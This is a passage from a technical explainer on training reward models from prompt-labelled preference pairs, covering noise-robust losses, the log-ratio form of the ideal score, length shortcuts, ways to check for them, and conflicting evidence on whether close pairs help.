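where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the marked response wins. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores the better of two similar answers about the wine stain 0.2 higher than the other. The loss is 0.60 if the label is right and 0.80 if it is wrong. For an easy pair with a gap of 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. A wrong label produces a gradient 1.2 times as large as a correct label would on the close pair, and 20 times as large on the easy pair. A single wrong label therefore does less harm on a close pair, but close pairs still cause trouble because so many of their labels are wrong.

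If the labels on such a pair are right with probability a, the average loss is lowest when the better response scores log(a/(1 − a)) higher than the worse one. This difference is 0.30 at the 57.4% accuracy from the RLCD paper's simplified model. Random errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it as long as more than half the labels are right.

Lambert points out that training has to take the logarithm of each probability before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. With labels that are right 57.4% of the time, the average probability would keep rising as the score difference grew, so maximising it would push the reward model's predictions towards certainty on pairs where they should be uncertain.

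### Allowing for wrong labels

**Graded labels** replace the winner and loser with a probability p that the first response is better:

−p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(Δ))

Here Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this loss with p as the average probability that annotators prefer the first response, so a divided panel gives a value near one half. A model judge's stated probability can also serve as p, but if those probabilities stay near one half, the reward model learns very small score differences. In the RLCD experiments, RLAIF's 7B reward model, trained on graded labels, ranked most of the human-labelled helpfulness pairs correctly, but Yang and colleagues report that it gave the preferred response an average probability of only 0.508. RLCD's reward model, trained on binary labels, gave it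 0.601. Small differences can still rank responses correctly, but during PPO they may be too small relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

**Label smoothing** lowers the confidence of every label by the same amount, for example from 1 to 0.9. This keeps training from making the reward model's score differences on easy pairs ever larger, but it doesn't distinguish doubtful labels from reliable ones.

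**A correction for a known error rate** assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong at random:

−log[(1 − ε) × σ(Δ) + ε × (1 − σ(Δ))]

This correction suits mistakes that are equally likely on every pair, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. Errors in prompt labels occur mostly on close pairs. In the simplified model, they also occur exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry formula allows for, so adding a correction to the standard loss counts them twice. With ε set to 0.3, the best score difference for pairs whose labels are right 60% of the time rises from 0.41 to 1.10. For pairs whose labels are right 70% of the time or more, there is no finite best difference.

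**A margin** c requires the marked response to lead by more than it otherwise would:

−log σ(Δ − c)

The developer can set the margin c based on the expected quality difference, so that pairs generated at full strength get a large margin and close pairs get almost none. Liu and colleagues used a margin of this kind, with an upper and a lower limit, in a modified DPO, but they didn't test one in a reward model.

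The table applies each loss to the close pair that the reward model separates by 0.2. The last column gives the score difference that the model would eventually learn if the labels on this pair were right 60% of the time.

| Loss | Label right | Label wrong | Difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Graded, always 0.6 for the marked response | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
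| Smoothed to 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Corrected for 30% errors | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| Margin of 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

All five losses train the model to score the better response higher, so the choice mainly affects the size of the score differences and how quickly the model learns them. The standard loss is a sensible default for prompt labels. Graded labels make more sense when the prompt label differs from a judge's label, or when annotators disagree about a pair.

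### What a reward model learns from prompt labels

With unlimited data, it is possible to work out exactly what prompt labels teach. Let P₊(y) be the probability that the positive setting produces a response y to a given request, and P₋(y) the probability that the negative setting does. A reward model sees two responses, y and z, in no particular order. Either the positive setting produced y and the negative one produced z, which has probability P₊(y) × P₋(z), or the reverse happened, which has probability P₊(z) × P₋(y). The label favours y only in the first case, so the odds that it does are

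[P₊(y) × P₋(z)] / [P₊(z) × P₋(y)]

The standard loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of these odds. One score achieves this for every pair:

r*(y) = log [P₊(y) / P₋(y)]

Adding a constant to all the scores for one request changes nothing.

Suppose the advice to blot the wine stain and rinse it in cold water has a probability of 0.3 under the positive prompt and 0.1 under the negative one, and the advice to use a hot wash has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The ratios are 3 and 0.5, so the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the cold-water advice, which scores 1.8 points higher.

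The cold-water advice scores higher because the positive prompt makes it more likely. The formula has no term for quality, so if the positive prompt had made the hot wash more likely, the reward model would have learned to score the hot wash higher.

The score R that Liu and colleagues used to check prompt labels is exactly r*(a₁) − r*(a₂). They calculated it from the language model's own probabilities, so their results roughly show how good a reward model could become by learning everything in the prompt labels. With Llama 2 13B, the sign of R matched 80.4% of human labels on pairs the model had generated, but only 53.6% on pairs from other sources. Llama 2 70B, used as an ordinary judge, matched 66.2% and 62.3% respectively. A trained reward model has to rely on patterns that recur across many responses, so it might do better than R on unfamiliar text.

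### Where else the ratio appears

Researchers used classifiers to learn ratios like this before RLCD. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It shows that a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from the expert and the learner recovers the log ratio of their probability densities. The classifier's labels apply to single examples, while prompt labels apply to pairs.

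More recent work reads a reward directly from a language model's probabilities:

- *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the log-probability of a response with an expert's demonstration in the prompt, minus its log-probability without the demonstration. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) describes this difference as a measure of how well the demonstration explains the response.
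- *CRISP* (2026) replaces the demonstration with an instruction to be concise, so each token earns a positive reward if the instruction makes it more likely.
- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. In theory, the log ratio recovers the reward used in training, apart from its scale and a constant for each request.

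The theory in the last example works because the training explicitly maximised a reward. Writing "helpful response" in a prompt does not guarantee that the output maximises a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* therefore has to assume that a model shown a good demonstration behaves approximately like the improved model it aims to train. RLCD needs a similar assumption about its two prompts.

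### Why weaker prompts leave the ranking unchanged

Suppose a developer generates both responses with PREADD, using strengths α₁ and α₂ of one steering prompt. If the formula applied to whole responses, the ideal score would be

r*(y) = (α₁ − α₂) × log [P(y | steering prompt) / P(y | plain prompt)]

plus a constant. Both prompts include the user's request. Strengths of 1 and 0 give the full log ratio, while strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 give a fifth of it. The second reward model would have smaller score differences than the first but would rank all responses in the same order.

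The smaller scale makes the order harder to learn. If two responses differ by 0.5 at full strength, the higher-scoring one is labelled as better 62% of the time. At strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, they differ by 0.1 and this falls to 52.5%, so the developer needs about 25 times as many labels to learn their order. If they differ by 5 at full strength, the higher-scoring one is labelled as better 99% of the time at full strength and 73% of the time at 0.6 and 0.4, so the order is fairly easy to learn either way.

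Weakening the contrast also changes which responses appear in the training data. This data omits most possible responses, so including more responses like those the reward model will later score could help even if the ideal ranking stays the same.

The equality isn't exact in practice, because PREADD rescales the probabilities after every token. Each rescaling adds to the ideal score a term that depends on the text so far, and these terms can differ between responses. For the word after "The film was" in the earlier example, the term is about 0.001 in size at strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, where the two rescalings nearly cancel, and 0.39 at strengths of 2 and 1. The terms can add up over a long response, even at moderate strengths. A plausibility threshold can cause a bigger problem if it bars a token at one strength and allows it at the other, since that token would then reveal the label. Activation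 steering has no equivalent formula, so a vector could favour different responses at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

If a prompt misstates the attribute, generating more pairs or adjusting the control strength won't correct the error. Correcting it requires outside information, such as human choices, a judge's labels or an automatic check.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, reached a similar conclusion while training a reward model to recognise which language model had written a response. Each training example contained two responses from one model and a third from another. The reward model learned to score a pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This requires no human labels, but it doesn't establish which model's responses are better. They note that a criterion for ranking responses often has an opposite criterion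 that reverses the order. They therefore had people rank three responses to each request and used the rankings for a second stage of training. Their 7B reward model then matched human preferences on 81.0% of science and technology pairs, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model they tested.

### How shortcuts enter the score

The formula for r* also shows why a reward model can learn shortcuts. If the positive prompt makes responses longer as well as more helpful, length raises the ratio, so the ideal reward model rewards length.

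RLCD's helpfulness data gives an idea of the size of this effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the preferred response was the longer one in 63.1% of pairs. If length is roughly normal, that corresponds to a gap of 0.47 standard deviations between the two prompts. The corrected estimate of the quality gap for the 7B helpfulness pairs was 0.94. If quality and length vary independently within each setting, the ideal score is

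r* = 0.94 × quality + 0.47 × length

with both measured in standard deviations. An extra standard deviation of length then makes up for half a standard deviation of lower quality. On a close pair, length can easily decide the result. If the responses differ by 0.1 in quality and by 1 in length, length contributes five times as much to the score difference. Weakening the prompts doesn't solve this if it reduces both gaps by the same proportion. These figures are only illustrative, because quality and length are probably related and the quality gap is itself uncertain.

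Stock phrases can affect the score in the same way. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) examined a related reward, based on how much more likely feedback makes each token, and found that generic tokens received nearly as much credit as tokens specific to the problem. Generic tokens may be easier for a reward model to learn because they recur across requests, as "Thank you" and "Sorry" did in RLCD's early experiments.

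### RLCD's long answers

After training with 7B data, RLCD's model wrote 118 tokens on average in response to the helpfulness requests, compared with about 35 for RLAIF's. With 30B data, the averages were 108 and 85. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be more helpful, and that RLCD was better at learning this.

Imitation alone doesn't explain the length of the final model's responses. The 7B context distillation model was trained directly on responses to RLCD's positive prompt, and its own responses averaged only 34 tokens. Singhal and colleagues found that the responses in RLCD's helpfulness pairs averaged 45 tokens. PPO therefore seems to have made the final model's responses much longer than those in its training pairs, as expected if the reward model scored longer answers higher.

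Length is only a warning sign, as one published example shows. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context distillation model replied "The light bulb." RLCD's model wrote a long paragraph that also mentioned the phonograph and the electric power grid, which is more helpful. But it wrongly credited Edison with the video camera and returned to the light bulb several times. RLCD also didn't always produce longer answers. On harmlessness requests with 30B data, its responses averaged 73 tokens, compared with 78 for RLAIF.

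Singhal and colleagues tested the role of length more directly. They trained their own reward model on RLCD's helpfulness pairs, used it to train a language model with PPO, and grouped the outputs by length in 20-token ranges. When they compared outputs of similar length, only 27% of the increase in reward remained, and the other 73% came from writing longer outputs.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target of 120 tokens. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model in 64% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for the model trained with the real reward model. Picking the longest of eight ordinary responses gave only 52%, even though those responses were longer than the ones from the model trained on the length formula. So the annotators weren't just choosing the longer answer, and PPO with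 the length formula must have changed something besides length. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model led the trained model to add description instead of repetition.

### Checking a reward model for shortcuts

A developer can run four checks before using the reward model. The first two are for length, but the same approach works for any other feature a program can measure.

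| Check | What to do | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Length-only baseline | Predict each label by choosing the longer response | The baseline does nearly as well as the reward model |
| Matched lengths | Test the reward model on pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10% | Accuracy falls towards 50% |
| New prompt wording | Generate test pairs with different prompts for the same attribute | Accuracy is much lower than with the original prompts |
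| Human-labelled close pairs | Have people label pairs of similar quality that played no part in training | The model does well on easy pairs but at or below chance on close ones |

In Singhal and colleagues' experiment on RLCD's pairs, the reward model matched 80% of the prompt labels, compared with 63.1% for length alone. The model had learned more than length, but its scores still depended heavily on length, with a correlation of 0.67 between score and length among eight responses to the same request.

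Singhal and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by balancing the data so that the preferred response was shorter as often as longer. The correlation fell to around zero on two other datasets, but only to 0.62 on RLCD's data. Features that usually accompany length, such as extra detail, may still have predicted the labels. Accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, but the reward model isn't necessarily worse, because the test labels came from the same prompts and contained the same shortcut.

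Another method worked better. It added pairs in which a rejected response to one request was ranked above a preferred response to a different request, to train the reward model to favour relevant answers. The correlation fell to 0.43 with no loss of accuracy. However, the language model trained with this reward model wrote even longer responses than before, and simulated annotators preferred it to the standard version in only 44% of comparisons.

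Keeping only existing pairs with matched lengths can leave few examples, whereas rewriting responses gives more control. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a test that uses rewrites based on 300 pairs from RewardBench 2. Some rewrites had the same content but different lengths, and others drifted off topic. A good reward model's scores should barely change with length, and it should score the on-topic response clearly higher than the one that drifts.

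Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from the same prompts won't reveal a shortcut caused by the prompts' wording, because the test pairs contain it too. RLCD used sixteen pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, so a developer could train on data generated from twelve of them and test on data from the other four. If several descriptions mention politeness, they should all go on the same side of the split. A harder test would reverse the suspected shortcut, for example by asking for short responses in the positive prompt and long ones in the negative prompt.

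*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) provides a ready-made test of this kind, called PreferenceHack. GPT-4o-mini rewrote wrong answers to make them longer, turn them into lists or give them a more positive tone, while keeping their factual errors. Each type of change has its own set of 920 test pairs. A reward model that scores below 50% on one of these sets is probably relying on the feature that GPT-4o-mini added.

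Only a check against human labels can show whether the reward model has learned the intended attribute. The 2,000 human-labelled pairs in the RLCD experiments weren't limited to close ones, so they don't show how the reward model performs near the boundary. The harmlessness test in *Constitutional AI* was easier still, because it used only responses that people had placed at either end of a five-point scale, according to Yang and colleagues.

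To build a test set of close pairs, a developer can ask several annotators to choose the better response in each pair and say how large the difference is, then keep the pairs where most of them call the difference slight. With 400 pairs, the measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Random mistakes in the human labels pull the measured accuracy towards 50%, so accuracy near chance may mean that the reward model hasn't learned fine distinctions or that the labels are too noisy. Accuracy clearly below chance suggests that the model has learned to favour something associated with lower quality.

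### Reward models that resist shortcuts

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several of the many methods that try to stop a reward model from using a shortcut. ODIN trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Crome adds altered examples that teach the reward model to tell real improvements from changes in style. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often make the same errors. That limitation applies strongly to prompt-labelled pairs, since every model trained on them learns from the same prompts.

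Most methods also require the developer to know what the shortcut is. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons in a trained reward model that respond to five known types of bias, and changes their activity when the model scores a response. It sets the number of neurons to change for each type by searching 16,807 combinations on validation data. A developer who hadn't noticed that the prompts encouraged apologies, for example, wouldn't know to look for neurons that respond to apologies.

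Removing one shortcut can also make a reward model rely more on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a model relies on several shortcuts, correcting for length shifts training pressure towards the rest, particularly flattery and expressed confidence. It cites earlier work in which balancing the data by length and using a separate length output each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people preferred the longer answer.

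Even a targeted correction may not work. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four reward models already trained against length bias still tended to score longer responses higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. A further correction significantly raised the correlation for one model, from 0.37 to 0.44, and made no significant difference for the other three. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be better.

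*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment for prompt-generated pairs. The researchers deliberately added a flattering phrase to the data as a shortcut for predicting the label, much as an echoed prompt might be. On tests containing the phrase, a standard reward model scored 11.4 percentage points lower than one trained on clean data, while their method, CausalRM, lost 1.7 points. On data from a different source, the standard model lost 5.8 points and CausalRM lost 1.1.

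A developer could run the same experiment on generated pairs by adding a harmless phrase to most of the preferred responses in a copy of the training set. If a reward model trained on this copy is much less accurate when the phrase appears in the rejected response instead, it would probably also learn shortcuts that the developer hasn't noticed.

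## Whether close pairs improve reward models

A developer who has reliable labels for close pairs still has to decide whether to train on them. In theory, a reward model learns more from a close pair than from an easy one, provided the close pair's label is accurate enough. The experimental results conflict. Researchers define difficulty in different ways, and many train a language model directly on the pairs without measuring a reward model.

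### How much one label can teach

Because reward models learn by logistic regression, a standard formula gives the information in one label. Information here means how precisely the label fixes the weight that the reward model gives to some feature of a response, such as accuracy or tone. If each label carries half as much information, the developer needs twice as many for the same precision. When two responses differ by z on that feature, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins is p, one label carries

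p(1 − p) × z²

The first factor is largest for a close pair. It is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.045 when they differ by 3.

Wrong labels can reverse this advantage. Suppose mistakes flip a share ε of the labels at random. The label then favours the better response with probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the first factor becomes

(1 − 2ε)² × [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)]

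| Share of labels flipped | Equal scores | Scores that differ by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 2% | 0.23 | 0.087 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.008 |

At the same error rate, the close pair carries more information than the easy pair. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when the two responses are too similar. If 2% of the easy pair's labels are flipped, the close pair carries less information once mistakes flip more than about 20% of its own labels. At 30%, it carries 0.04, less than half as much as the easy pair.

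The second factor, z², depends on how much the responses differ in content, and two equally good responses can differ a lot. One answer about the wine stain might leave out the blotting and another the detergent. If they are equally useful overall, a preference between them shows which step matters more. Two answers that differ only in "cold water" and "cool water" are also close in quality, but z is tiny. If z is 0.1 instead of 1, even a perfect label on the close pair carries only 0.0025, about a fortieth of the information in a perfect label on the easy pair. Lightly editing one response to make the other therefore reduces the total information, although what remains is mostly about the attribute the developer changed.

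Prompt labels need a separate calculation because they become less reliable as the prompts get weaker. Suppose the reward model has to learn that quality matters and that an unrelated feature, such as tone, does not. Under the assumptions of the RLCD paper's simplified model, it needs the fewest pairs when the prompt gap is about 1.75. It needs about twice as many at a gap of 3, one and a half times as many at 1, and more than four times as many at 0.5. The corrected gap estimates for RLCD's data were all below 1.75, so weaker prompts would probably have made those datasets less informative.

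### Pairing the best response with the worst

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested pairs chosen to be far apart in quality, the opposite of close pairs. They trained a base model on half of a human-labelled dataset of Reddit summaries. A language model then wrote 64 summaries of each additional post, and the base model picked the best and the worst in a knockout tournament. They trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled pairs and these best-worst pairs.

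The table compares this with two other ways of adding pairs. The last column shows how useful the reward model was for choosing summaries. The reward model chose the best of 64, and a separate model trained on human preferences compared that choice with a single ordinary summary.

| Pairs added to the human-labelled data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
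| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pairs of random summaries are often close in quality, and adding them slightly lowered accuracy. However, the base model supplied the labels, and on close pairs those were little more than guesses. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about close pairs labelled by a better source. Keeping only the best-worst pairs on which the base model was most confident improved the results further.

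The effect may differ for human labels. Pace and colleagues cite earlier research on summaries that found keeping only high-confidence human labels made reward models worse. They suggest that the filter left too little data, or that noisy pairs near the decision boundary are still useful when people label them.

Some ways of building pairs also made the reward model less accurate but more useful. Pairing the best summary with a random one lowered accuracy by 1.4 points but raised the win rate by 1.8. Repeating the best-worst procedure over several rounds also lowered accuracy on human-labelled pairs while improving the summaries the reward model chose. This is probably because the human-labelled pairs came from other models, so accuracy on them did not measure how well the reward model ranked the new model's own summaries.

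A reward model can still learn fine distinctions when trained on widely separated pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that, in theory, the difference between the ideal scores of any two responses grows in proportion to N, the number of responses sampled. It grows fastest when the model often writes responses that rank between the two, so close neighbours gain the least from a larger N. The paper suggests changing the model that writes the responses, or filtering them first, to widen the score differences that matter most, such as the one between a correct solution and a plausible near miss.

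### Selecting the pairs that a model finds hard

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, chose hard pairs from existing datasets. They measured difficulty using each response's implicit reward, which is higher the more DPO raised the probability that a language model gives that response. The gap is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and used them to train a separate 2B reward model.

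The table gives that reward model's accuracy on RewardBench. The first figure in each cell is the overall score, and the second is for Chat-Hard, a part of the benchmark with more subtle or misleading pairs.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% / 63.4% | 68.8% / 51.6% | 70.1% / 60.4% |
| Skywork | 75.9% / 77.9% | 71.9% / 64.3% | 78.1% / 68.9% |
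| UltraFeedback | 73.3% / 64.3% | 70.2% / 59.8% | 73.9% / 60.3% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% / 71.0% | 73.9% / 69.4% | 75.6% / 71.3% |

Training on the selected pairs gave better results than training on the same number of random pairs for every dataset. The selected pairs beat the full dataset overall only for SHP, but on Chat-Hard they did so for three of the four datasets, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a reward model to make fine distinctions. For Skywork, however, the selected pairs gave 61.4% accuracy on reasoning, compared with 83.5% for the full dataset. Response length explains only part of the benefit, since training on the longest 10% of Skywork's pairs gave 73.0% overall.

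The hardest pairs were much less useful on their own. Training on only the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps gave an overall accuracy of 62.8%. Accuracy rose to 70.6% with the closest 10% of pairs and peaked at 71.1% with the closest 15%. Sample size may explain some of the difference, but 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs.

These pairs may not be close, because Qi and colleagues ranked them by the signed gap. A pair in which the selecting model scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one has a large negative gap, so it ranks as harder than a pair with a gap of zero. If the model scored the rejected response higher in a quarter of all pairs, it would have done so in every pair in the selected 10%. Some of those pairs would be mislabelled, and in others the label would be correct and the model's scores wrong.

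*RightDiff*'s 5,000 boundary comparisons suit an uncertain model better, since the reward model's verdicts on each of them varied. Such pairs also suit the reinforcement learning algorithm, which compares several judgments of the same pair and reinforces the better ones. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the algorithm learns nothing from a pair when the verdicts are all right or all wrong.

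*RightDiff*'s results depended on the reward used in training. After supervised training, its 8B model scored 84.2% on RewardBench and 73.5% on RM-Bench, where style can be misleading. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct verdict raised the RewardBench score to 85.4% but lowered the RM-Bench score to 71.8%. It also raised the share of correct verdicts that rested on the wrong evidence from 11.5% to 21.6%. When the reward also required the model to identify the relevant differences, the scores rose to 86.1% and 76.1%, and the share resting on the wrong evidence fell to 5.1%. Training on hard pairs with only a label can therefore encourage shortcuts. The ablations don't compare the boundary pairs with 5,000 random ones, so the improvement may have little to do with how the pairs were chosen.

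### Training a language model directly on the pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the distance between responses more systematically, but they trained language models with DPO rather than training reward models. They sampled up to 400 responses to each request and scored them with ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They built datasets from responses at fixed points in the score distribution, such as one or two standard deviations above the average.

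The usual choice, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, worked less well with large samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The table shows the win rates for other pairs drawn from 400 samples.

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: 2 SD above average |
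|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below average | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below average | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Average | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above average | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above average | 28.4% | – |

This decline seems to come from the lowest-scoring responses themselves, and isn't evidence that closer pairs are better in general. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 3 standard deviations from the average. Pairing the highest response with one 2 standard deviations below average then gives nearly the same score gap as pairing the lowest with one 2 standard deviations above. Yet the first pairing gave a win rate of 49.1% and the second 39.4%. The flaws in the lowest-scoring responses may be too unusual to teach the model much about ordinary mistakes.

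The closest pairs gave the worst results, although even they improved on the original model. When the highest-scoring response was paired with one 2 standard deviations above average, the training loss hardly fell. Xiao and colleagues think the model could not tell the two responses apart. Errors in the labels, which came from ArmoRM, would have a similar effect.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also found that difficult pairs hurt DPO. They trained models on random halves of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and treated pairs with a high loss as difficult. On UltraFeedback, including the more difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The harm appeared with four language models, on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset.

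### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues discard the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep. The loss is −log σ of the scaled gap in implicit reward, so the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest signed gap. Gao and colleagues measured the gap with models trained on the other half of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a Llama 3 model that had already been through several rounds of DPO.

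Neither method isolates pairs whose gap is close to zero under the measuring model. If that model agrees with 75% of the labels, these pairs lie about a quarter of the way up the ranking from hardest to easiest. Qi and colleagues' hardest 10% and the easiest half that Gao and colleagues kept on UltraFeedback would both exclude them. Both results could therefore be correct without providing evidence about close pairs.

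Label errors remain a plausible explanation for the harm. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help, and concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 40% of the reversed labels had originally been wrong, 60% would be wrong afterward. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner dataset.

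Random errors spread across a dataset do little damage to accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a small reward model stayed above 61% accuracy on held-out pairs when up to 30% of the training labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half of its labels replaced at random still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, compared with 53.2% when all of them were random. Easy pairs probably explain much of this, because enough of their labels remain correct for the model to learn the general direction of the preferences. Errors concentrated on close pairs would leave the easy pairs intact, so overall accuracy might hardly change even though the errors could remove most of the information about fine distinctions.

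Label errors can also strengthen a reward model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about preferences, so the model ranked responses partly by length even though nothing in the data supported doing so.

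*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that noisy labels harm reward models, but provides little evidence about pairs that are truly close. In its simulation, the reward model made worse choices as the share of ambiguous pairs grew. The simulation made a pair ambiguous by giving it a random preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the true difference between the two options, so some clearly better options were slightly less likely to be preferred than the worse ones.

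Model capacity may matter too. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on increasing shares of a dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. They conclude that larger models can learn from harder pairs. Larger models might also tolerate more wrong labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Hard pairs still improved Qi and colleagues' 2B reward model on Chat-Hard, so a small model can learn something from them.

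DPO could be the problem, because it can handle nearly identical responses less well than a reward model does. The one study that used the same selected pairs for both doesn't support this. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the selected 10% beat the full dataset on seven of eight measures with DPO, a better record than with reward models. They suggest that a difficulty measure taken from DPO suits DPO best.

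The type of reward model may also affect how much harm wrong labels do. *PaTaRM* (2025) compared a conventional Bradley-Terry model with one that writes out its reasoning. The reasoning model reached its best results with 10% to 20% of the labels flipped, while the Bradley-Terry model fell to chance when half were flipped. Labels carry no information when half are flipped, so a model trained on them should fall to chance, and one that stays accurate must be relying on what it knew before training.

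### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests the 2023 suggestion. Pace and colleagues, and later Shen and colleagues, trained reward models on RLCD pairs, but both used the prompts at full strength. Deshpande and colleagues varied the strength of activation steering, but their classifiers judged single texts rather than pairs.

A direct test could extend the pilot for choosing a control strength by training one reward model per strength, each on the same number of pairs, and comparing the models on close pairs labelled by people. It would need enough close pairs at each strength to measure label accuracy at that strength. Training a second set of reward models on judge labels for the same pairs would show whether any harm came from the closeness of the responses or from the labels.

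### Mixing easy and close pairs

Until someone runs that test, developers who use close pairs should probably not train on them alone. A reward model trained on the hardest 5% of SHP performed poorly, and so did Tang and colleagues' small judge when trained only on the hardest fifth of their pairs. Easy pairs have reliable labels, and they may also keep the reward model accurate on tasks that the close pairs don't cover.

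The 20% break-even point gives a rough test for including close pairs, but it is hard to apply. If a careful labeller would choose the better response 60% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels gives an accuracy of 56%, and flipping 30% gives 54%. Telling these two accuracies apart reliably would take nearly 10,000 human-checked pairs from each source of labels. It is easier to train reward models on different mixtures and compare them. For example, a developer could build three equal-sized datasets with 0%, 20% and 50% close pairs, train a model on each, and test each model separately on easy and close pairs.

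There is a good argument for introducing close pairs late in training. An untrained reward model gives most responses similar scores, so easy and close pairs produce gradients of about the same size, and easy pairs have better labels. Close pairs have an advantage only after the model has learned to separate the easy ones. *RightDiff* follows this order, with 50,000 pairs in the first stage and 5,000 boundary pairs in the second.

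The order of the training pairs may matter less than the choice of pairs. Logistic regression on fixed features has a single best solution, so order has no effect if training continues until it reaches that solution. Order can matter in practice because developers often stop after one pass through the data. In Gao and colleagues' DPO experiments, however, sorting the easy pairs by difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, and most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs.

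A developer who adds close pairs in a second stage should keep some easy pairs in the mixture, so that mistakes in the new labels don't undo what the model has learned. It also makes sense to choose close pairs after the first stage, because some pairs that looked difficult at the start will have become easy.
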